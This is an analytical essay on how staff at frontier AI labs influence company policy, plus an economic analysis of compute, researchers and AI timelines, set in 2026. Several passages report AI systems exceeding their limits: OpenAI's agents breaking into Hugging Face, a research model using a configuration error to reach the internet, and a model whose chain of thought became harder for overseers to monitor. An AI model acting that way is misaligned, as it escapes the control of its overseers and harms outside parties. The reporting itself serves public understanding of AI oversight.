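Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Of the four directors who had voted against him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat. Fortune (2024) described the three who left as focused on the safety of general AI. Staff had therefore used their power against some of the people best placed to restrain the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on OpenAI's governance team, later told Fortune that employees who tried to publish research on the risks of general AI faced a "chilling effect".

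Staff also had money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital had been about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year, and the crisis put the sale in doubt. If an engineer planned to sell $3 million of shares and thought Altman's return would raise the chance of the sale from 20% to 95%, his return would raise her expected proceeds by $2.25 million. The sale went ahead after he came back.

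The same engineer might have signed because she admired Altman, because she thought OpenAI couldn't pursue its mission without most of its staff, or because everyone around her had signed. Business Insider later reported that some employees had felt pressured to sign.

Loyalty, money and purpose all gave her a reason to sign, so we can't tell from her signature which mattered most. A researcher could compare employees who were about to sell shares with those who had joined too recently to have any. But only about 70 employees didn't sign, and some of them may have been on holiday. Nobody had to carry out the threat, so we also don't know how many would have left.

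### Non-disparagement terms and whistleblower law

OpenAI also used equity to discourage former staff from criticising it. In May 2024 Vox reported that the company had asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, and that anyone who refused could lose vested shares. The agreement barred them from mentioning that it existed. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth.

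Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the clause. But the threat of losing equity can keep people quiet even if no one carries it out. After the story appeared, OpenAI dropped the clause and released former employees from the promise, except where it was mutual.

In June 2024 a group that included nine current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter asking AI companies for more transparency and better protection for whistleblowers. Several current employees backed it anonymously because they feared retaliation, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a ‘Reckless’ Race for Dominance* (2024).

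California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It bars developers of frontier models from punishing safety staff for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, such as an incident that could kill more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Staff can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a manager. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The largest developers must also let staff report concerns anonymously inside the company. Since August 2026, European Union law has protected people who report breaches of the EU's AI Act.

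The California act doesn't protect someone who takes the same concern to a newspaper or an outside research group. It also covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks. An engineer who notices a danger while training a model has to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. That law mainly protects people who report illegal conduct, and much of what worries people about general AI is legal.

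### The letter and the resignation of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the software company Hugging Face. Later that month, more than a thousand staff at leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter calling for slower development, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Jasmine Wang, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that she and 1,385 others had signed it. In a post quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, she guessed that they made up 8–10% of all frontier-lab employees. According to Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, 394 of the signatories worked at OpenAI.

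This is a far smaller proportion than the 91% of OpenAI staff who signed the 2023 letter. Those staff threatened their own board, whereas the 2026 signatories asked the American government to slow the whole industry. Executives can more easily support the 2026 request, because a company that slows down with its rivals doesn't fall behind them.

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and urged other researchers to "call for different conditions", according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*.

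Coxon told Mills that he had been at Anthropic for four months and would have received his first shares after six. Giving them up makes his warning more credible, since he could have kept quiet for two more months and received them. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he had criticised OpenAI just as harshly. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that the pressure to race would make it do so later.

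Coxon's influence came from publicity, since Anthropic could easily manage without one recent recruit. His post had more than 115 million views by the next day. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, a leader of Anthropic's alignment work, publicly agreed with him. By 12 September, Anthropic had promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and Altman had said OpenAI would do the same.

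Curi reports that OpenAI's staff also claim to have helped move it from resisting regulation to working with lawmakers in several states. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits. Brockman also cancelled a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised.

### The three dismissals at OpenAI

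In late September David Robinson, a senior member of OpenAI's safety systems team, resigned and criticised its "unimpeded optimism" in *The Atlantic*, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). On 1 October OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers: Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni.

All three had spoken publicly about the dangers of AI. Korbak had written that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

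They were also trying to keep models' reasoning readable. Most leading models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and safety staff check it for signs of misbehaviour. Astra can pass information through some of its layers more than once before it writes anything, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* quotes OpenAI's finding of a "substantial decrease" in how well people could monitor Astra's chain of thought. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company hadn't gone very far in this direction.

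In September OpenAI's security team asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the company suspected them of leaking details of its model designs to an outside researcher. The team found that some had turned on disappearing messages in their Signal chats with him. A week later OpenAI called all three to meetings at the same time and fired them. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) identifies the researcher as Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research.

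The three say they were given different reasons. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR when it investigated the Hugging Face breach, and says OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR. Balesni says OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She had once needed access to the inbox for recruiting, and says she had asked the IT department to remove her access.

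OpenAI said it had fired the three safety researchers for breaking clear rules on sensitive information, not for raising concerns. In a statement of 9 October, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company claimed that the breach went beyond what the researchers had described, but it did not say what the breach was. The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company and say they never received a written explanation.

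It remains unclear who is right. The different reasons don't prove that OpenAI invented them, since three people can break three different rules. Disappearing messages look suspicious to a security team, but many people use them for privacy. Safety staff who work with outsiders every day have more chances to break a confidentiality rule than other colleagues, so an honest investigation could have caught three critics. But as Understanding AI points out, OpenAI would deny retaliation whether or not it had retaliated, so its denial is weak evidence.

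The dismissals can discourage other staff from complaining, whatever the reason for them. If an employee with $4 million of unvested shares thinks a complaint carries a 5% risk of dismissal, complaining costs her $200,000 on average. She can't judge this risk well without knowing why her colleagues were dismissed. The three researchers asked for clear rules on working with outside safety groups, and Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's response will be an early test of whether it wants to reassure its staff.

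On 29 October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Altman what the researchers had shared and why this justified firing them. They also asked for a promise that OpenAI would not fire people for sharing safety information, and gave the company until 13 November to reply.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. One was METR, although Balesni had feared the company would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with it. Another, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

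### Organising without resigning

Some staff would rather organise than resign. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, published in November 2026, argues that they could do so without a formally recognised union. American labour law protects two or more workers who act together over working conditions. Automating research would plausibly count as a working condition, since researchers could lose their jobs to it. Staff could also strike over safety issues unrelated to their working conditions, but the company could legally fire them for it.

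Organised staff at different companies could also support each other. If Altman told researchers to build a model that was harder to monitor because Anthropic would otherwise build one first, they could ask Anthropic's staff to refuse too. The essay suggests that competition law restricts agreements between workers less than agreements between companies. But a court might object if workers agreed on which models their employers could build, which goes well beyond pay and conditions. American labour law also excludes supervisors, who may include some of the most influential researchers. A strike would need wide support too, and Wang estimates that at least nine in ten frontier-lab employees did not even sign the letter to the government.

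### Staff and founder votes at Anthropic

Anthropic has given its employees a vote, though a narrow one. Its registration statement divides the company's shares into five classes.

| Class | Who holds it | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others, including the founders | 49.9% of the vote on general shareholder matters |
| E | Employees other than the seven co-founders | "Certain limited matters" |
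| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires it |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |

Only classes A and N give their holders a financial stake in the company. Each founder has one vote on how to use the class F share, so any four of the seven can decide every general shareholder vote, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. These votes include the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose.

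The trust is an independent body whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, it can't dismiss Dario Amodei directly, but it could elect directors who would. Neither the trust nor the shareholders run the company from day to day, so employees can't use their class E shares to stop a release or save a colleague's job.

Mowshowitz takes the document to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, employees could help the founders overrule the trust that is meant to restrain them, or protect it by refusing. The founders' control will end once most of them have left. Their class F share will then disappear and the board will divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains. Outside shareholders would then need longer to take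 over the board.

Formal voting power may matter less than it seems to. OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman in 2023, but most of them lost their seats because the staff threatened to leave. If the trust's directors tried to remove Amodei, Anthropic's staff might make the same threat. Many of them own valuable shares and might expect the price to fall if he left.

### Did researchers change company policy?

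Executives explain the recent changes differently from their staff. An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company welcomes internal debate but bases its policy positions on what it sees in its technology and how fast that technology is improving. Sources close to the companies said that executives were also adapting to safety incidents and a political backlash. If some regulation is coming anyway, a company may do better to help shape it than to fight it.

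The timing doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because the Hugging Face breach alarmed staff, politicians and executives at once. The response to staff who raised the same concerns before the breach is more useful evidence. According to the House Democrats, who cited *The New York Times*, two OpenAI employees had warned executives months earlier that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, and the executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI has since built new monitors, which flagged the breach more than 30 hours in advance when the company replayed it.

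As in the previous case, OpenAI seems to have acted on staff warnings about its own security only after an incident. Staff had complained for years, including to the board, that too many people could read internal documents and code, according to a Reuters investigation summarised in Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (roughly, "OpenAI, warned for years by its own employees"). One source said that in August 2026, the month after the breach, the company moved about a quarter of the engineers who run its production systems to security work.

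The evidence that staff changed OpenAI's politics is stronger. A source close to the Trump administration complained to Curi that researchers had "neutered" the company, which suggests that some people in Washington were pushing it the other way. State lawmakers and public opinion may still have mattered more. Cancelling a $25 million donation is also much cheaper than delaying a model. Korbak says he had warned for months that people were losing the ability to monitor models' reasoning, but OpenAI still released Astra in September.

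OpenAI made a more expensive concession when it paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, but this followed a series of incidents. Staff pressure may also be most effective when combined with incidents. The breach got executives' attention, while employees such as Korbak helped outside investigators find out what the agents had done. To isolate the influence of staff, we would need a case in which they won a costly delay to a model before anything had gone wrong. None of the changes that OpenAI's researchers claim to have won meets that test.

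## How staffing and incentives affect the speed of development

Pay, missions and visa rules affect when general AI arrives only if the number and quality of a lab's staff affect its speed. Similarly, a researcher who threatens to leave a frontier lab has power over it only if the lab would work more slowly without her. A lab that is short of chips may not work any faster with twice as many people.

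### People and chips

Economists study this with a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output. Let L be the researchers' labour, K the compute they have for research, and R the amount of research they produce. Then

R = [aL^q + (1 − a)K^q]^(1/q).

The number a is the weight on labour, and q sets how easily one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution, which measures this ease, is 1/(1 − q). When the elasticity is 1, q is zero and the formula becomes R = L^a × K^(1−a).

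Suppose a is 0.5 and a lab starts with one unit of each input. It then hires many more researchers but gets no more chips.

| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the researchers | Output with 100 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 30 times |

At an elasticity of 0.5, people and chips are complements, so each is of little use without the other. Most of the new researchers would be waiting for chips to test their ideas on, and output could at most double, however many were added. At 1, output has no ceiling, but multiplying it by 3.2 takes ten times as many people. At 2, people can substitute well for chips by planning experiments more carefully, dropping weak ideas sooner and learning more from small tests.

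If the true elasticity is near 0.5, most of the incentives that draw people into the labs have little effect on the speed of development, and a lab that wants to move faster should buy chips. Someone who gets more out of the chips is valuable at any elasticity, so the huge pay offers of 2025 aren't evidence that it is higher.

### An estimate from four labs

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made a first attempt to estimate this elasticity for frontier labs, using figures they collected on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The main estimates use 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

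A lab that wants its research cheaply will use more of whichever input gets cheaper. If a researcher costs w, a unit of compute costs r, and the lab has H researchers, the production function implies that

ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/r),

where σ is the elasticity. Whitfill and Wu could therefore estimate σ from how much compute per researcher rose as chips got cheaper relative to people. They got 2.58, which means that when the relative price of researchers doubled, labs used about six times as much compute for each one.

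Because a bigger model may need bigger experiments, they then tried a second version that replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a lab can run at close to the size of its largest model. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that labs need people and large experiments in fixed proportions, as a taxi firm needs drivers and cars.

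The two versions disagree because they use different prices for compute. The first uses the price of chips, which fell relative to wages. The second uses the price of one near-frontier experiment, which rose relative to wages because the largest models grew so fast. Labs spent a growing share of their money on compute throughout, which looks like switching to the cheaper input in the first version and like being unable to do without the more expensive one in the second.

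The second version also depends on research compute, for which the data are weak. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for it, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, the ratio that The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went on work other than final training runs. A constant error would not matter, since it would change only the constant in the equation, but if the ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong. The second could be badly wrong, because it in effect assumes that the number of large experiments never changed.

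Whitfill and Wu also had to use total headcount, which includes operations and product staff, and to estimate many wages from job advertisements and salary websites. Their two estimates were 2.30 and −0.01 when they used only DeepMind, which has the best wage data, and 1.49 and −0.77 when they used only the years from 2020. When they calculated the price of compute differently, the first estimate dropped from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but with a value below 1, a fixed supply of chips would slow a growing research staff much more.

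Data from four companies can't settle whether clever researchers can get round a shortage of chips. The companies all faced falling chip prices and trained bigger models over the same years, so the 27 observations contain much less information than 27 independent ones would. The study is more useful for showing that the answer depends on whether small experiments can predict what works in large models. Researchers can do this with few chips if small experiments are reliable guides, but not if the ranking of methods often changes as models grow, as it did for methods A and B in the earlier example.

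### Newer figures

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), written by nine economists including Whitfill and Wu, calls Whitfill and Wu's earlier findings inconclusive. Most of the more recent numbers come from other models or other industries. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83, but takes this from an existing model of AI and the economy. The figure is also for a different kind of substitution, between people and the compute that runs AI researchers, and leaves out the compute for experiments.

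Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes an argument by Epoch AI that complementary inputs are common elsewhere in the economy. Its example is American manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is 0.7. If AI research had the same elasticity, and compute and researchers had equal weight, ten times as many researchers with the same compute would produce 2.4 times as much research, and no number of researchers could produce more than about five times as much. But manufacturing may be a poor guide, because a researcher can redesign an experiment to need less compute more easily than a factory worker can redesign her job to need fewer machines.

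Earlier work usually assumed a value for the elasticity of substitution between scientists and compute. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022), for example, assumed a value of 1, then tested how much this affected its results.

A lab could measure how labour and compute affect its speed much better by giving randomly chosen teams different amounts of each. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this but acknowledge that it would be expensive. A cheaper option is to vary AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest is to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

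### Why headcount misleads

The formula treats L as identical labour, but researchers differ enormously in ability. Tadepalli points out that the usual economic model implies that enough first-year computing students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. This is hard to believe, because adding more people who don't know which experiment to run doesn't make up for lacking someone who does.

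Extra researchers also repeat each other's work, and they make the easiest discoveries first. Economists often write the growth rate of technology A as

g = δ × R^λ / A^β,

where δ is a constant. If λ is 0.7, doubling research effort makes progress only 62% faster, because of duplication. The β term covers the growing difficulty of new ideas. Removing duplicated text from training data helped AI models a lot, for example, but a lab can discover this only once.

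OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year since late 2022, according to an estimate Tadepalli cites. If the speed of progress were proportional to staff, three years of such growth would have made progress 12 times faster. Cunningham and colleagues instead describe algorithmic progress as smooth and steady, with the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falling by about two-thirds a year. Much of the hiring may therefore have been necessary just to keep progress at the same pace, though the two estimates cover different years and nobody outside the labs knows much about training efficiency since 2024.

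Moving a researcher from one company to another doesn't change total headcount. Suppose Lab A has 100 researchers, Lab B has 50, and each has 100 units of compute. With an elasticity of 1 and a = 0.5, A produces 100 units of research and B about 71. If B hires 25 people from A, both produce about 87. This eliminates A's 41% lead but raises the combined total by only 1.5%, from 171 to 173. Even this may overstate the change, since the two labs may be making the same discoveries.

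When general AI arrives may also depend more on the fastest lab's progress than on the total across labs. In this example, the fastest lab slows down when B hires from A, so a bidding war that spreads talent across labs could delay general AI slightly, while one that gathers the best people at the company with the most chips would speed it up. Meta's offers in 2025 could have had either effect.

### How automation changes the value of a researcher

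AI agents that do researchers' work raise L without the company hiring anyone. Suppose they raise L tenfold while the compute for experiments stays the same and a is again 0.5. The table compares the value of a little more labour, or a few more chips, before and after this increase.

| Elasticity | Value of extra labour, compared with before | Value of extra chips, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
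| 0.5 | 3% | 3.3 times |
| 1 | 32% | 3.2 times |
| 2 | 66% | 2.1 times |

The middle column applies to a person whose job the agents can do. If people and chips are strong complements, hiring one more of these people is worth almost nothing to the lab.

A researcher who chooses experiments well gets more research out of the same chips. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and chips is 0.5, making the chips 10% more productive raises research output by 4.8% before AI agents automate research work and by 9% afterwards. If the elasticity is 2, the gain falls from 4.9% to 2.4%, though of a much larger output. Automation therefore increases the relative importance of good judgement when chips are the bottleneck. The researcher's advantage lasts only while she judges better than the agents, and so far they seem to be worse at choosing research directions than at engineering.

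Tasks that AI can't do limit the gains too. In Tadepalli's model, if people must do a share h of the tasks themselves, unlimited AI labour can raise research output by at most

(1/h)^(1/(1−σ)).

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.61, AI can make research at most about 6 times faster when people must still do half the tasks, and about 60 times faster when they must do a fifth. These limits assume that managers move people to the tasks AI can't do. A lab that kept its researchers writing code that AI could write would gain much less.

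METR (2026) used similar reasoning to interpret Anthropic's report that engineers were merging eight times as much code. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work is 1, producing eight times as much code makes them about 2.8 times (8^0.5) as productive. If AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, they become about 2.3 to 2.7 times as productive. These estimates depend on the new code being as useful as the old, which it may not be.

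The agents also use chips. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. A lab now has to decide how much compute to use for generating ideas and how much for testing them.

### Can faster research sustain itself?

Better AI can speed up the research that produces the next AI. Cunningham and colleagues call this the core feedback loop. If the loop is strong enough, progress keeps accelerating with no additional people or compute, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. The loop is strong enough if the product of three quantities is greater than 1.

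1. How much algorithmic efficiency improves when research effort rises. Both have been growing about threefold a year, so Cunningham and colleagues put this at about 1.
2. How much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable.
3. How much more capable AI becomes when efficiency improves. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines many benchmarks, and get about 6.5.

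The second quantity therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra ECI point would have to raise research effort by more than about 15%. When the third quantity is 6.5, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points. The next doubling takes roughly twice as much research effort, so the loop keeps going only if those 4.5 points double research effort.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual rise at about 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain, which is about 9% a point when compounded over those 16 points. The gain would have had to be roughly tenfold to meet the threshold.

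Even 9% is probably too high for this period as a whole, because people tend to overrate the help they get from AI. In a METR (2026) survey, METR's own staff, who knew of earlier evidence for this, reported the smallest gains of any group. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest points may be worth more than the first ones as agents take over whole tasks. In a note for METR (2026), two of the researchers who wrote the paper called its calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

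Tadepalli's model adds a second condition. AI has to become more efficient, so that the same chips do more research, and also learn to do a larger share of the tasks. If it only becomes more efficient, the tasks left to people slow down the research as a whole, while learning new tasks without becoming more efficient spreads a fixed amount of AI labour over more of them.

Tadepalli measures the second kind of progress using METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. From the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. In the main estimate, automation is well above the required threshold of 1, at 3.45, while efficiency is only just above it, at 1.07. When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49%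 of the draws.

Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. The figure depends on headcount, among other things. The 1.07 comes from comparing efficiency growth of about 2.5-fold a year with staff growth of about 2.4-fold. Cunningham and colleagues assume that total research inputs, including chips, have tripled each year, which would reduce the 1.07 to 0.84, too low for an explosion. Tadepalli also finds that better data on efficiency would reduce the uncertainty more than better data on all the other inputs combined.

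### The argument over an intelligence explosion

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) make perhaps the strongest case that progress could accelerate dramatically, in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They calculate that once AI matches expert researchers at about today's running costs, one frontier developer's present compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. They also cite estimates that each doubling of research effort has made AI between 2.3 and 3.7 times as efficient. If this continued after full automation and nothing else slowed development, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

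The case against an intelligence explosion rests on real constraints, such as limited compute. If experiments must grow with the largest models, millions of AI researchers will spend most of their time waiting for chips. In Whitfill and Wu's model, an elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour below 1 rules out an explosion with fixed compute unless new ideas become easier to find as the field advances, which they consider fairly implausible.

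Some algorithmic improvements may also work only on larger models. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms don't increase capability until the lab gets more chips.

A burst of progress could end early if AI improves only some of the steps in training. If two steps each use half the compute and AI nearly eliminates the compute needed for one of them, the whole process becomes only about twice as efficient. AI could also improve quickly at programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, without improving much at other office work.

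The two sides agree on what would count as evidence. Chan and colleagues accept that a software-driven explosion would be impossible if experiments needed compute in proportion to the largest training runs, and say the evidence on this is mixed. They also think current productivity gains are below the level required. The two sides disagree mainly about how soon that could change. Until labs publish what they spend on people, experiments and AI agents, outsiders can't rule out either a rapid acceleration or a short burst.

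### Forecasts from inside and outside the labs

Current and former employees of frontier labs have given some of the earliest dates for AI milestones. Cunningham and colleagues cite Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who in May 2026 gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. He means the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

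Outside panels usually expect slower progress than lab leaders do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey of AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with unusually good forecasting records. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that general AI exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century moves the experts' median to the late 2050s. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) had already found that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of lab leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

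These forecasts concern very different events, however.

| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Jack Clark | AI could build its own successor | 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | A company would give up its human coders before its AI | Median mid-2028 |
| Superforecasters | AI succeeds at 80% of eight-hour software tasks | Median 2028 |
| Experts | AI succeeds at 80% of eight-hour software tasks | Median 2030 |
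| Superforecasters | General AI | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
| Experts | General AI | Median 2050, if before 2100 |

The survey counts a system as general AI only if it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person. A lab could automate its own research years before any system passed this test as a judge, a therapist and a primary-school teacher. The panel expects general AI about twenty years after AI can do long software tasks, so differing definitions could account for most of the gap in dates.

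The wording of the question may add a few more years, because most panellists might not agree that general AI exists until some time after it does. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct an earlier report because of an error involving a similar question, which asked panellists to predict what the panel would conclude.

The disagreement is only partly about definitions. The median expert on the panel also forecast that, by the end of 2026, the longest software tasks AI could complete with 80% success would be 3.4 hours long. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours. The outsiders may have been too cautious even when the question was precisely defined.

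Some of Anthropic's staff had presumably used Mythos before then, so they had private information. But seeing a model a few months early gives a forecaster only a few months' head start. Early access can explain a twenty-year difference only if it showed her something that changed her view of the whole trend, such as agents that choose good experiments.

Financial incentives probably matter more for executives, who raise money by promising rapid progress. They explain Kokotajlo's forecast less well, since he had been willing to give up his OpenAI shares. Selection could explain it better, through who joins the labs and which few people there publish forecasts. The panel also has selection effects, and it isn't entirely an outside group, since its experts include some industry leaders.

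Nobody can tell from the available evidence how much of the remaining gap each cause explains. To find out, a researcher would have to ask a random sample of lab staff and a matched group of outsiders the same precisely worded question. If the staff already gave earlier forecasts than the outsiders before joining the lab, selection would be the likely cause. If their forecasts moved earlier after they saw unreleased models, the likely cause would be private information. To test for incentives, the researcher could compare employees who hold a lot of shares with colleagues who do the same work but have sold theirs.

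### The training pauses of 2026

In 2026 executives changed the timing of development directly by stopping some of it. On 18 August OpenAI announced it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The company said its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it tested smaller models, in a statement quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*.

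OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the company's slowdown in training to the Hugging Face break-in and to early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in its safety policy. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI also moved resources towards safety.

The second pause came in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This time OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and using them internally. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and they found previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used data-compression tool, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI resumed training on 1 October,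 11 days after stopping, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports.

The two pauses lasted 25 days in total, or about 7% of a year. This is an upper estimate of the research time OpenAI lost, because neither pause stopped all work. In August the company kept training smaller models, and when it restricted Astra that month, extra work on other models offset most of the fall in chip use. But some projects waited longer than the stated dates of the pauses suggest. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that a significant number of workloads stayed paused until OpenAI had moved them to more secure systems.

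Anthropic's delay was longer. Mynavi News reported that the company put off pretraining its next model by more than six weeks. The delay applied to one stage of one model, so it isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's figures either.

The new safeguards may eventually delay OpenAI more than the pauses did. Fortune (2026) reported that the safeguards add an average of 20% to the compute needed for parts of training. If they affected half of a year's training and the company had no extra chips, the same work would take about five weeks longer. But OpenAI is buying chips quickly. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. At that rate, a company would add 20% to its supply in about eight weeks.

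A pause also delays general AI by less than its own length if chips keep arriving, because research restarts with more compute. Even a complete 25-day stop at OpenAI would therefore have delayed its progress by somewhat less than 25 days. The date when any company first builds general AI could move by even less, since OpenAI's rivals did not all stop at the same time. It would move by more if the pauses led other companies to slow down too, or if the safeguards made every later model slower to train.
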